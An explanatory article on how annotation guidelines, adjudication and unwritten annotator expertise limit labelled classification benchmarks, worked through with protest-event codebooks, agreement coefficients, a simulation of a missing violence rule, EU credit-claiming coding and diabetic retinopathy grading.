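# How Annotation Guidelines and Unwritten Annotator Expertise Limit Labelled Classification Benchmarks

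## What a labelled benchmark is and who decides its labels

A labelled benchmark is a collection of items, such as news articles, photographs or chat messages, each with a label giving the category people decided it belongs to. Researchers use benchmarks to test classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They run the classifier on the items without the labels and count how often its output matches them. A high score is the usual evidence that a classifier works.

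Annotators, the people who assign the labels, work from written instructions that define the categories and explain how to choose between them. Computer scientists call these instructions an annotation guideline, and social scientists call them a codebook. The label that a benchmark treats as correct for an item is its gold label. A score measures how closely a classifier reproduces the gold labels, which depend on the instructions and the people who applied them. If the instructions leave a case open, someone still has to choose a label, and the classifier's answer is marked right or wrong against that choice.

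### From a concept to a gold label

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) describes a hypothetical political scientist who is studying whether large, peaceful protests turn voters against a government. The political scientist needs to know which articles in a news collection report a protest. In one of the paper's examples, a news report contains the words "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses", and someone has to decide whether that counts as a protest.

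Researchers have to define "protest" before anyone labels anything. A study of peaceful protest should leave out violent events, while a study of unrest in general would include them. Halterman and Keith compare four published codebooks that each define protest differently, so the window-smashing sentence has no gold label until someone picks a definition.

The next step is to write the definition down. A research group at Koç University in Istanbul, which records protests from news reports in India, China, South Africa and elsewhere, published its guideline as *Global Contentious Politics Database (GLOCON) Annotation Manuals* (Duruşan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022). The manuals define protest events as politically motivated collective action outside the official channels of political participation. At least one participant must be a non-state actor. The event must have happened already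 or be under way, and the article must normally place it somewhere more specific than a country. The manuals also give long lists of borderline cases, which count election rallies but not canvassing, and include product boycotts even though these have no specific location.

The case of the angry youths is harder to label. Duruşan and colleagues include ransacking and arson when they arise from a politicised conflict between social groups, and exclude fights and petty crimes that lack a political, economic or identity-based motive. The label therefore depends on why the youths were angry, but the sentence gives no reason. Under the manual, annotators treat attacks on prominent public figures as protest events unless the motive was certainly personal, but the rules for classifying articles have no such default for attacks on shops. Annotators must also decide from the article and the manual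 alone, even if they remember the incident. If the rest of the article gives no motive either, two careful annotators can read the same rules and choose different labels.

Training is supposed to reduce such differences. The annotators in the Koç project, described in *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2020), were master's students and doctoral candidates in the social and political sciences. An expert on each country's politics briefed them before they began. For *Corpus-Level Evaluation for Event QA*, Halterman, Keith and colleagues (2021) trained annotators to label a set of reports on the 2002 violence in the Indian state of Gujarat. They discussed the instructions with the whole group, ran a practice round on documents they had already labelled, and then added frequently asked questions to the instructions.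 Such additions record some of what annotators learn in training, though some of it may remain unwritten.

After training, at least two annotators normally label the same items without conferring, because agreement reached by talking would be weak evidence that the guideline works. When they disagree, an adjudicator decides on a single gold label. In the Koç project, two people labelled every article, and the adjudicator was a supervisor, a social scientist who also maintained the manuals.

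Other projects settle their labels in different ways, and outsiders often cannot find out how. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers to which adjudication applied, 34% used a majority vote and 14% had a skilled annotator settle the labels by hand. The method was unknown for 46%.

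A project can also discard disputed items. In *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, senior annotators verified the results, and the team dropped any sentence whose ambiguity nobody could resolve. Quality control as a whole removed about 18% of the annotated sentences. A benchmark made this way is probably easier than the material it came from, because some of the hardest cases have been removed. Klie and colleagues recommend extending the guideline to cover such cases rather than deleting them, and publishing each annotator's labels alongside the gold ones.

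So the report about the youths may be labelled a protest, given another label, or left out of the benchmark. If it is included, a user who downloads only the gold labels will see one category and no sign that anyone was unsure about the label.

### Scoring a model

Once the gold labels exist, researchers can score a model against them. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that learns a task from labelled examples, on part of their Indian news articles. They then tested it on held-out data, the labelled articles they had not used for training. A newer large language model can attempt the same task without examples, from a prompt that contains the guideline, and is scored the same way.

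It starts from a confusion matrix, a table that compares gold labels with the model's answers. Here is an invented one for 100 articles, ten of which have the gold label "protest".

| | Model: protest | Model: not protest |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold: protest** | 6 | 4 |
| **Gold: not protest** | 2 | 88 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the model matches the gold label, here (6 + 88) / 100, or 94%. A program that always answered "not protest" would reach 90% without finding a single protest, so researchers also score each category separately.

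Precision is the share of the model's "protest" answers that match the gold label, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of gold protests that the model found, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.67 for the protest category and 0.97 for "not protest". Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the safest cases. Macro F1 averages the categories with equal weight, however rare each is, and here it is 0.82. In the Koç project, BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.89 on held-out Indian articles and 0.82 on articles from China.

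Now suppose the window-smashing report is one of the four protests that the model missed, and that the adjudicator had labelled it "not protest" instead. Recall would rise to 6 of 9, and F1 for the protest category would rise from 0.67 to 0.71, without any change to the model.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

Projects usually report how often their annotators agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Like accuracy, it can be high just because one category is very common. If nearly every article is "not protest", two people who label at random, but use each category about as often as it occurs, will agree most of the time.

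Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the annotators achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The two invented cases below have 100 articles each and the same raw agreement. In both, each annotator labelled five articles "protest" that the other did not.

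| | Balanced category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators chose "protest" | 45 | 5 |
| Only one of them did | 10 | 10 |
| Neither did | 45 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced case, each annotator used "protest" for half the articles. By chance, both would choose it 0.5 × 0.5 of the time and both would reject it 0.5 × 0.5 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the rare case, each used it for a tenth of the articles. Chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The low figure is fair, because at least one annotator saw a protest in 15 articles and they agreed on just five of those. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* describes a more lopsided case, where one category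 covers 95% of the items. Chance agreement there is 90.5%, so annotators who agree 90% of the time are doing worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e. Here D_o is how often the annotators' labels actually differed, and D_e is the chance level, meaning how often two labels drawn at random from all annotators' pooled labels would differ. In the example where protests are rare, the pool holds 200 labels, 20 of them "protest", so D_e is 18.1%. The annotators differed on 10% of the articles, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45. Alpha and kappa are nearly equivalent for two annotators with complete data. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls them mathematically equivalent, but kappa keeps each annotator's label frequencies separate, so the two coefficients differ more when one annotator uses a category much more often than the other.

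Alpha is practical because it handles any number of annotators and missing data. It can also be far lower than the raw agreement rate. In a worked example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is 0.095.

Krippendorff's rule of thumb, as Klie and colleagues report it, accepts annotations as reliable when alpha is 0.8 or more and allows only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. A widely used scale for kappa calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Beyond Clean Text* uses that word for its kappa of 0.72, but an alpha of 0.72 would allow only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. The Koç annotators' alpha averaged above 0.75 for whole articles and above 0.65 for single sentences. Klie and colleagues regard all such cut-offs as arbitrary, which seems right, since none of them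 depends on what the labels are for.

### Consistency and correctness

Agreement coefficients measure how consistently annotators label, not whether their labels match the intended definition. If both annotators assume that angry young people in a street must be protesting, they will label the window-smashing report and every report like it as protests. Their kappa will be 1 even if the definition requires a political motive that none of the articles mentions. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with an example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

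This happened in the Koç project, which had trained annotators and a detailed manual. The supervisor re-examined a tenth of the labels on which both annotators had agreed and found about 2% of them wrong. The team also trained classifiers on part of each batch, used them to predict the rest, and checked by hand every label that differed from the prediction. About half of those labels were wrong. With these and similar checks, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues corrected around 10% of all annotations. The project's own staff judged which labels were wrong, so if the supervisor had misread the manual, these checks could have missed it.

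The same annotator may also label the same item differently on different occasions. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label items from four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own answers 74% of the time and matched one another 67% of the time. The study used only 50 items per task. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these items, so ordinary material would probably give higher figures. But a single annotator's label on a disputed item is an unreliable standard for scoring a model.

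Low agreement can result from a vague guideline, careless annotators, or a question on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a joke is offensive. Halterman and Keith exclude questions of that last kind and consider only tasks in which a complete guideline would determine one right answer for every document. Under that assumption, it makes sense to call a gold label wrong.

### When a model and a gold label differ

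Suppose the benchmark labels the window-smashing report "not protest" and a model answers "protest". *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) separates three possible sources of such a mismatch, all of which appear in the confusion matrix as the same false positive. If the guideline counts property damage as protest only where the article reports a political motive, and this article reports none, the model misapplied a clear rule, and a better model or prompt may help. If the guideline requires a political motive but has no rule for articles that don't mention one, the rule was unclear. More training might get the model to match the adjudicator's choice, but it wouldn't clarify the rule. If the guideline counts any crowd attack on businesses as protest, the gold label is wrong.

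## Category definitions that leave cases undecided

A gap in a guideline can make a gold label wrong or arbitrary. A political scientist studying peaceful protest might write a guideline with no rule on violence. An annotator who then labels a violent march "protest" breaks no rule, but the label is wrong for the study. If neither the guideline nor the study's purpose gives a reason to count or exclude a two-person vigil, the vigil's gold label is arbitrary, and another adjudicator could have chosen differently with equal justification.

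Halterman and Keith divide annotation errors by their cause. A conceptualization error results from an incomplete definition in the guideline, while an operationalization error results from misapplying a definition. The annotator who labelled the violent march made a conceptualization error. If the guideline had excluded violence and the annotator had overlooked the rule, the same label would have been an operationalization error. Both terms come from work on measurement in political science, where researchers start with a "background concept", the loose set of meanings that a word like "protest" has in ordinary use. They turn it into a "systematized concept" by writing a definition before they measure anything.

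Better models, better prompts and more careful annotators reduce only operationalization errors, since they can't supply a missing rule. Halterman and Keith define expert annotators as people who never make operationalization errors, so under this definition an expert's wrong label can only come from the guideline. Real experts do make these errors, as the supervisor's checks in the Koç project showed, so the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in a real project. To identify which kind caused a wrong label, someone has to compare the item with the guideline and know what the researchers meant to measure.

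### Three ways to define a category

The simplest definition is the category's name. A researcher asks a model "Is this a protest?" and trusts that the meaning is obvious. A dictionary definition adds some detail. For example, WordNet, a lexical database, defines a protest as a public and often organised display of dissent. This suits many purposes but does not cover group size or violence. For most social science, Halterman and Keith recommend a stipulative definition, which gives the word a specific meaning for a particular project. It can include conditions that a dictionary would not, such as a minimum of three participants.

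Human annotators used to push researchers to stipulate definitions. In a pilot round, they would ask whether a strike counted as a protest or how many people made one, and the researchers had to decide. A large language model will return a plausible label from the category's name alone, a problem that Halterman and Keith call silent failure. One of their examples is their own 2021 work on the Gujarat violence, which gave a model the question "Did police fail to act or not intervene?" without defining intervention. They don't measure how much such omissions changed results. They acknowledge that the prompt may also contribute to silent failure, because requiring a model to output only a label prevents it from returning a question.

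### Four guidelines for the same word

The four guidelines that Halterman and Keith compare all have a stipulative definition of protest or demonstration:

- ACE, short for Automatic Content Extraction, was a research programme on finding events and other information in text. Its rules are in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005).
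- ACLED, short for Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, records political violence and demonstrations around the world.
- CAMEO is a coding scheme behind several datasets that software compiles from news reports. Parus Analytics' *14: Protest* sets out its protest category.
- The Crowd Counting Consortium records political gatherings in the United States, under rules in the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*.

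| Does it count? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by participants | Yes, including riots | No, this is a riot | Yes, but violence against people has another code | Property damage counts; events organised mainly to hurt people do not |
| Small groups | No, needs "a large number of people" | Yes, from three people | Yes, no minimum | Yes, no minimum |
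| Strikes | Yes | Only with a demonstration | Yes | Until April 2023 |
| Online protest | Probably not, needs "a public area" | No, must be in person | No rule | Yes |

The guidelines also differ on whether to include rallies in support of a person or policy. According to *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024), the Crowd Counting Consortium includes them, while CAMEO leaves them out of its protest category. The four definitions suit different purposes, and none is more accurate than the others. A model that matches one set of gold labels perfectly would score badly on another.

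A definition can also change within one dataset. The Crowd Counting Consortium stopped recording strikes on 1 April 2023, partly because a Cornell University project already tracked them. A benchmark that mixed records from before and after that date would treat identical picket lines differently. The consortium recommends filtering out the earlier strikes, but warns that the filter can also remove student climate demonstrations, which its coders previously labelled "strike".

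Even these detailed definitions don't settle how to label the report of angry youths smashing the windows of businesses. Because the youths destroyed property, the event is not a protest under ACLED's rules, whatever their motive. It is a riot if the group had at least three members. The annotator must then choose between "violent demonstration" and "mob violence", the subtype for crowds outside a demonstration, but the sentence doesn't indicate whether there was a demonstration. The choice matters because ACLED groups violent demonstrations with other demonstrations and mob violence with political violence.

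CAMEO counts violent protest as protest. One of Parus Analytics' examples is a prison riot in which inmates smashed furniture to protest against their detention. But when youths damage businesses without stating a grievance, an annotator can't tell whether it was a protest or vandalism. The Crowd Counting Consortium's definition has the same difficulty, even if the businesses are in the United States. It counts anti-capitalist protesters who break a Starbucks window as taking "direct action", because the damage relates to their political claims, but it would not count youths who broke the same window for fun.

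ACE defines a demonstration as a large number of people coming together to protest or demand official action. A text that mentions only "a group" might mean five people or five hundred. One of the Linguistic Data Consortium's examples is a rioting crowd that broke windows and overturned cars. The example doesn't mention what the crowd wanted, so an annotator could reasonably conclude that a riot needs no stated demand. Smashing windows also easily fits ACE's "attack" category, which covers violent acts that cause harm or damage.

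Only ACLED's definition settles whether this was a protest, because its rule on property damage doesn't depend on motive. Under the other three, the label depends on facts that aren't in the sentence.

### Four kinds of gap

Gaps in a guideline take several forms, and more careful wording can't close all of them. The simplest is a missing boundary. For example, a guideline that defines a protest as a public gathering to express a political grievance works for a crowd of hundreds. But if an article describes a woman who stood alone outside the town hall with a placard, the definition leaves open whether one person can be a gathering. *Defining Protest and Protest Events* describes the same pattern in protest research, where nearly everyone agrees on the core idea but borderline cases cause difficulty. In one of its examples, rallies in seven cities on the same day could be one protest or seven.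 The Crowd Counting Consortium's rule is to give each city its own record.

Two clear rules can also conflict. Suppose annotators must label any gathering outside a government building "protest" and any act of worship "religious event". A prayer meeting on the steps of parliament fits both labels, and no rule sets which takes priority. ACLED avoids some of these conflicts by ranking its event types, so a peaceful protest that turns into a clash with police on the same day is coded as a single riot.

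A codebook on political violence in Pakistan, which Halterman and Keith reproduce in part, gives conflicting guidance on what counts as a riot. Its entry for "riot" excludes clashes with state forces, such as students fighting the police. But it makes an exception when a single event involves two or more clashes and the police take part. If students fight the police twice in one afternoon, the exception makes it a riot even though the example suggests it isn't.

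Some categories are defined only by what other categories leave out. A guideline might define "protest" and "riot" in detail and put every remaining political event in a fallback category, "other political event". If forty people walk together to a ministry to hand in a petition, an annotator who isn't sure whether that is a protest gets no help from the definition of "other", which depends on the definition of "protest". Doubtful cases then end up in "other" alongside events that clearly belong there, and any change to the definition of "protest" also changes what "other" covers.

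CAMEO has a fallback code for protests, which annotators may use only when they can't tell which specific kind of protest a report describes. But Parus Analytics illustrate it with a report of Palestinians who refused to work for a day in protest. That sounds very much like a strike, which has its own code.

Finally, a distinction can be finer than the text can support. Suppose a guideline clearly defines planned and spontaneous protests, and an article reports only that "about fifty people marched through the centre on Friday evening." The article doesn't contain the information needed to choose between the two labels. The choice between ACLED's two kinds of riot has the same problem when the only evidence is the sentence about the youths. A default, such as "label the march spontaneous unless the article mentions an organiser", would make the labels consistent, but many of them would reflect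 the default and give little information about the marches.

### A simulation of a missing rule

Social scientists usually want labels in order to estimate something else, such as the effect of protests on voting. Statistical methods can correct such estimates for a model's labelling errors, using a smaller set of expert labels. Halterman and Keith ran a simulation to test whether these methods, or more accurate models, could make up for an incomplete guideline.

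The simulation used lists of made-up facts instead of real articles, so the true label of every document was known. In these lists, 20% of events met a basic definition of protest. Three more conditions were that the event was not a hunger strike (true of 96% of events), was against someone (90%) and was large enough (88%). Separately, 5% of events were violent. A true protest met all four conditions and was not violent, which was true of about 14% of documents.

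The outcome, which might be a change in the vote, followed this equation:

outcome = −2 + 1 × protest − 5 × violence + 1 × background variable + random noise

"Protest" and "violence" are 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the background variable could be a measure such as an earlier election result. A true protest therefore raises the outcome by 1, and the aim was to recover that figure from the labels.

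Halterman and Keith did 250 runs, each with 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 model labels. Under a complete guideline, the experts labelled every document correctly. The incomplete guideline had no rule on violence, and the experts who used it labelled violent events as protests too. The model used the same guideline as the experts but made random errors. Halterman and Keith then applied design-based supervised learning, which uses the expert labels to correct a regression for the model's mistakes.

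The corrected estimates centred on the true effect when the guideline was complete, but on the wrong value when it was incomplete. Making the model more accurate narrowed the spread of the estimates in both cases. With the incomplete guideline, they were still wrong when the model's error rate was close to zero.

Under the incomplete guideline, about a quarter of the documents labelled "protest" describe violent events, each of which lowers the outcome by 5. True protests raise it by 1, but the equation gives an average effect of about −0.54 for the two groups combined, so an analyst would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

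Most of that error, however, comes from assuming that the simulated experts label every violent event a protest, even if it fails the other conditions, as a bar fight would in real life. If they labelled a violent event "protest" only when it met the four other conditions, the same equation would give an effect of about 0.95, which is close to the truth. The simulation shows that this kind of bias can survive correction, but not that it is usually large. Its size depends on how many other events are labelled as protests because of the gap in the definition, and how much their outcomes differ from those of true protests.

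### Why statistical correction doesn't help

The reason is easier to see with a simpler question: how many of the 10,000 documents report a protest? For this, Halterman and Keith describe a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the share of documents that the model labels "protest" and subtracts the model's average error, which it estimates from the documents that experts have also labelled:

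corrected share = model's share in all documents − (model's share in the expert sample − experts' share in the expert sample)

The table applies this to the simulation's settings, for a model that gets 10% of its labels wrong at random. The figures are expected numbers of documents, with the expert sample scaled up to 10,000.

| | Complete guideline | No rule on violence |
|---|---|---|
| True protests | 1,445 | 1,445 |
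| Experts' "protest" labels | 1,445 | 1,945 |
| Model's "protest" labels | 2,156 | 2,556 |
| Correction | −711 | −611 |
| Corrected estimate | 1,445 | 1,945 |

In both columns, the correction brings the model's total into line with the experts', as intended. The experts who had no rule on violence counted 500 violent events as protests, so the corrected estimate includes them too.

A better model only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of the corrected share:

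1.96 × √(variance of model labels / 10,000 + variance of model's errors / 1,000)

An error here is a difference between the model's label and the experts' label, so the second term shrinks as the model agrees more often with the experts. With the 10% error rate and no rule on violence, the interval is 1,945 plus or minus about 210 documents. If the model always agreed with the experts, the interval would narrow to plus or minus about 78 documents. The true figure of 1,445 falls outside both intervals.

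Giving the complete guideline to the model alone doesn't solve the problem either. A perfect model would find the right 1,445 protests, but the correction would add 500 to match the experts. Halterman and Keith call this a procedural error and advise giving the complete guideline to the experts as well.

A benchmark has the same weakness because its gold labels serve as its expert labels. If the 1,945 "protest" labels were the gold standard, a model that followed the intended definition perfectly would be marked wrong on 500 of them. It would have an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 0.85 for protest, while a model that repeated the experts' mistake would score 100%.

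### Testing whether a guideline is complete

Halterman and Keith propose two tests, one of which is whether the guideline covers every aspect of the category that experts in the field agree is relevant and that might affect the later analysis. For protest, they suggest the nine aspects in their comparison, which include group size, violence by and against protesters, and online events.

None of the four guidelines covers all nine. CAMEO has no rule on online protest, ACLED doesn't mention civil disobedience, and neither ACE nor the Crowd Counting Consortium mentions hunger strikes. CAMEO's definition has this gap even though it is over 700 words long, compared with about 40 for ACE's. CAMEO dates from 2002, when few experts would have thought to ask about online protest, so a guideline that passes this test can become incomplete later.

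Not every omission matters, though. According to one entry in the Crowd Counting Consortium's list of possible changes to its own guidelines, the project's event types lack clear definitions. The entry suggests that the difference between a protest and a demonstration probably doesn't matter for most uses, but that strikes and direct actions are worth separating. Whether a guideline is complete therefore depends on how the labels will be used, and someone who reuses a benchmark for a new purpose may need category boundaries that were unnecessary for the original project.

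In the other test, a practical one, two experts label the same documents independently, using only the guideline, and should agree almost perfectly. Researchers can run this test on any guideline, but it exposes only the gaps that the two experts fill differently. It would miss the gap about violence in the simulation, which the experts fill in the same way. The test can also miss rare cases. If 5% of events are violent, a trial on 40 documents will contain about two violent events on average, and about one trial in eight will contain none.

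Halterman and Keith accept that no guideline can cover every case. Adding clarifications, examples and answers to common questions reduces conceptualization errors, but it may increase operationalization errors because longer guidelines are harder to apply. As evidence, they cite research from 2024 and 2025 on language models that struggled with long prompts, though newer models may cope better. Long guidelines also give human annotators a lot to remember. The ACE event guidelines run to more than 70 pages, although only a small part concerns demonstrations.

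Both tests also assume, as Halterman and Keith do, that every document has one correct label. If a document has no single correct label, low agreement on it doesn't prove that a rule is missing, and a statistical correction has no true value to recover.

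## Rules and skills that annotators use but do not write down

Two annotators can agree on a case that their guideline leaves open because they have learned the same answer elsewhere. Suppose that an annotator on a project to label protests asks whether a woman standing alone outside a town hall with a placard counts as a protest. The supervisor decides that it does, and everyone who heard the decision then labels lone protesters the same way. If nobody adds the decision to the guideline, a new annotator or a language model that has only the guideline must guess.

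### How expertise gets into the labels

Many projects begin with calibration, in which annotators label a few texts, compare their answers and discuss the differences. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, deliberately skipped this step when they labelled texts from 14 political science studies. They were comparing people with language models, and calibration could have given the people shared interpretations that were not in the codebook. Their three coders, all doctoral students trained in political science, agreed with one another about as often as they agreed with recent models. The main comparison had no calibrated group, so it doesn't show how much calibration would have increased agreement.

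Discussion often continues after calibration. *Coding Procedure*, the documentation of a project that recorded political actors and their positions in news items, reports that pairs of coders labelled all the material and settled inconsistencies by discussion. The project frequently changed the pairs to avoid systematic errors. Rotation makes it harder for two coders to develop a private convention, but it also spreads conventions through the whole team, so agreement can rise even if nobody updates the guideline.

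Adjudicators add rules of their own. Each time an adjudicator settles a disagreement, the decision sets a precedent for similar cases, which annotators can follow if they hear about it. If they don't, the adjudicator may still remember it and settle the next case the same way, and then the gold labels follow a rule that even the annotators don't know.

Annotators also bring professional knowledge, which guideline writers usually rely on. A guideline for lawyers, for example, doesn't need to explain what an indemnity is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full guidelines for five datasets that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled. Among four models without extended reasoning, the best average accuracy was 68.9%, and the best score on each dataset ranged from 47.5% to 86.5%. Some of the shortfall was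 probably ordinary model error, since these models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger. Part of it may also be knowledge that the guideline writers took for granted, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### Unwritten rules and recognition skills

The supervisor's decision about the woman with the placard is easy to write down, but other expertise is much harder to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which most people can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs and can't follow the radiologist. After some weeks of looking at X-rays and listening to the radiologist's explanations,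 which would have meant little without the pictures, the student starts to see the signs of disease.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. People could state "relational" knowledge but don't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or haven't noticed that it matters. The other two kinds are hard to state. "Somatic" knowledge depends on the body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is an example. "Collective" knowledge comes only from living among the people who have it. Cycling through city traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what other road users expect.

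In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None of them succeeded from written descriptions alone; they needed contact with someone who had built one. Some builders had got an important detail, the length of an electrical lead, right without realising that it mattered. Annotators can also follow a convention without realising it. If everyone on a team happens to label reports by their headlines, nobody may think of that as a rule until an outsider labels one by its last paragraph.

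Tacit expertise in annotation can usefully be divided into unwritten rules and recognition skills. An unwritten rule is a convention that annotators share and could state, but that is missing from the guideline. It corresponds to Collins's relational knowledge. A recognition skill is the ability to tell cases apart in a way that the expert can't fully put into words, such as seeing a lesion on a scan or hearing that a compliment is sarcastic. Seeing the lesion is probably closer to Collins's somatic knowledge, and hearing the sarcasm to his collective knowledge.

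A project can add an unwritten rule to its guideline in a sentence once someone notices it, but more text soon stops helping with a recognition skill, which new annotators have to learn through labelled examples, practice and correction. It isn't always obvious whether an expert is using a rule or a skill, because an expert who claims to "just know" may be applying a simple rule without noticing. To check, a project can ask the expert to state a rule and then see whether a competent outsider can reproduce the labels with it.

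Many labels depend on both unwritten rules and skills. To label the window-smashing report, an annotator may need a convention about unstated motives and enough knowledge of the country's politics to recognise that a slogan in the article belongs to a banned party.

### The credit-claiming guideline

A guideline from research on the European Union provides the clearest available comparison between a trained team and outsiders. Hunter (2021), in *Home Style*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, collected what the leaders of seven countries told their parliaments and media after EU summits. Hunter divided 414 speeches into 6,012 paragraphs. Coders sorted each paragraph into one of four categories:

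- **Credit claiming:** leaders credit themselves, their government or their country for something good.
- **Credit sharing:** they credit the EU, its institutions or other member states.
- **Blame shifting:** they criticise the EU or other member states for something bad.
- **Descriptive:** they give no credit or blame.

Hunter later published the research as *Credit Claiming in the European Union* (2025). Tai and Li cite two measurements of how consistently people apply its guideline. Hunter's coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revisions to the guideline. Independent coders who applied the released guideline reached about 0.43. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, 0.78 is high enough for tentative conclusions, but 0.43 is too low for any.

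Alpha is easier to interpret as a rate of disagreement, but the conversion depends on how common each category is. According to Tai and Li, 60.5% of the paragraphs are descriptive, and Hunter's thesis counts only 41 cases of blame. The first row below uses these figures and assumes that claiming and sharing split the remainder equally. The second row converts the same alphas for a sample with equal numbers from each category.

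| Share of paragraphs on which two coders differ | Alpha of 0.78 | Alpha of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories as common as in the full collection | 12% | 32% |
| Four equally common categories | 17% | 43% |

If both groups labelled ordinary samples, then, outsiders disagreed on almost a third of the paragraphs and the trained team on about an eighth.

The guideline in Hunter's thesis leaves plenty of room for unwritten rules. Each paragraph must have one label, but leaders often mix claims within a paragraph. Hunter told coders to decide the dominant tone of such paragraphs using their "personal judgement and knowledge of the native tongue". In one example, Emmanuel Macron begins with what "we have agreed" on European defence, mentions France and Germany together, and then adds, "This is a proposal I had personally made". Hunter labels it credit claiming. A team that had discussed a few such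 paragraphs might conclude that a personal claim always outweighs shared credit. An outsider would have to infer that rule from the example, and could just as reasonably conclude that the last sentence decides the label.

Statements about the future are another likely source of disagreement. Tai and Li audited the guideline and found that it classifies wishes about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but also allows credit for things that haven't happened yet. If a prime minister tells parliament that Europe should adopt the plan that her government drafted, both instructions apply. Trained coders could have agreed on which one takes priority without changing the guideline.

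Recognition skill probably contributed too. Hunter tested agreement on 15% of the material with native speakers, who read the speeches in the original languages. A Danish reader may notice that a prime minister is taking credit in a phrase that looks neutral in translation. The coders also had a shared background. In the thesis, Hunter thanks six research assistants, many of whom were also his students, so some had probably learned how he thought about EU politics before they saw the guideline.

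#### How much of the drop comes from unwritten rules

Tai and Li take the gap of 0.35 to suggest only that some boundaries may depend on training, discussion or conventions that outsiders can't recover from the released text. Their caution is justified because the two figures being compared come from different people in different projects.

The outside figure comes from *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2026), by Eddie Yang and three co-authors, which mainly tested models. In a summary of an earlier version, Yang (2025) reported that the models' labels had low reliability compared with the original studies' labels, which came from people or trained classifiers. The models also agreed only moderately with one another. These results would be consistent with the original teams knowing things that weren't in their instructions, but weak models would produce the same pattern.

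The project's human coders had some practice. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the earlier version included labels by its own authors, who first coded the same 20 texts and reconciled their disagreements. If the 0.43 comes from that exercise, the outsiders had some calibration too, and people with only the guideline might have agreed even less. The gap would then understate the effect of training.

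Other differences could exaggerate it. Hunter's figure of 0.78 also appears in the thesis, where it is an average of separate tests for each country. Across countries, and including a second task in which coders recorded the policy issue, alpha ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. A single test on a different mix of countries or categories could have given a different result. For example, coders who differ on 32% of paragraphs have an alpha of 0.43 if the categories are as common as in the full collection, but 0.58 if all four are equally common.

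Practice would also raise agreement between annotators, even without any unwritten rule. Someone who has labelled hundreds of paragraphs will remember the written rules better than someone who has just read them, and will make fewer careless mistakes.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that the released guideline isn't enough to reproduce the team's consistency, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.35 gap is due to unwritten rules, or even set an upper limit. Researchers could test this by recruiting coders with similar backgrounds to label the same paragraphs and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would join the team's training sessions, another would only read the guideline, and the third would read a version with the team's conventions written into it. If the third group matched the trained coders, unwritten rules would explain most of the gap.

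### What specialists see

Medical images show recognition skill more clearly, because the written categories can be precise while the evidence for them is hard to see. The best-known case is *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018), which studied photographs of the retina. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels, on a five-step scale from none to most severe. The mildest grade above none requires only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that look like red dots.

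Ophthalmologists graded the photographs independently, and the study took their majority decision. Retinal specialists, who have further training in the retina, also graded the photographs, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. This consensus differed from the ophthalmologists' majority on 193 images. Missed microaneurysms were the most common reason, accounting for 36% of these differences. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as marks on the image that resemble disease, and 16% involved haemorrhages that the majority had misclassified.

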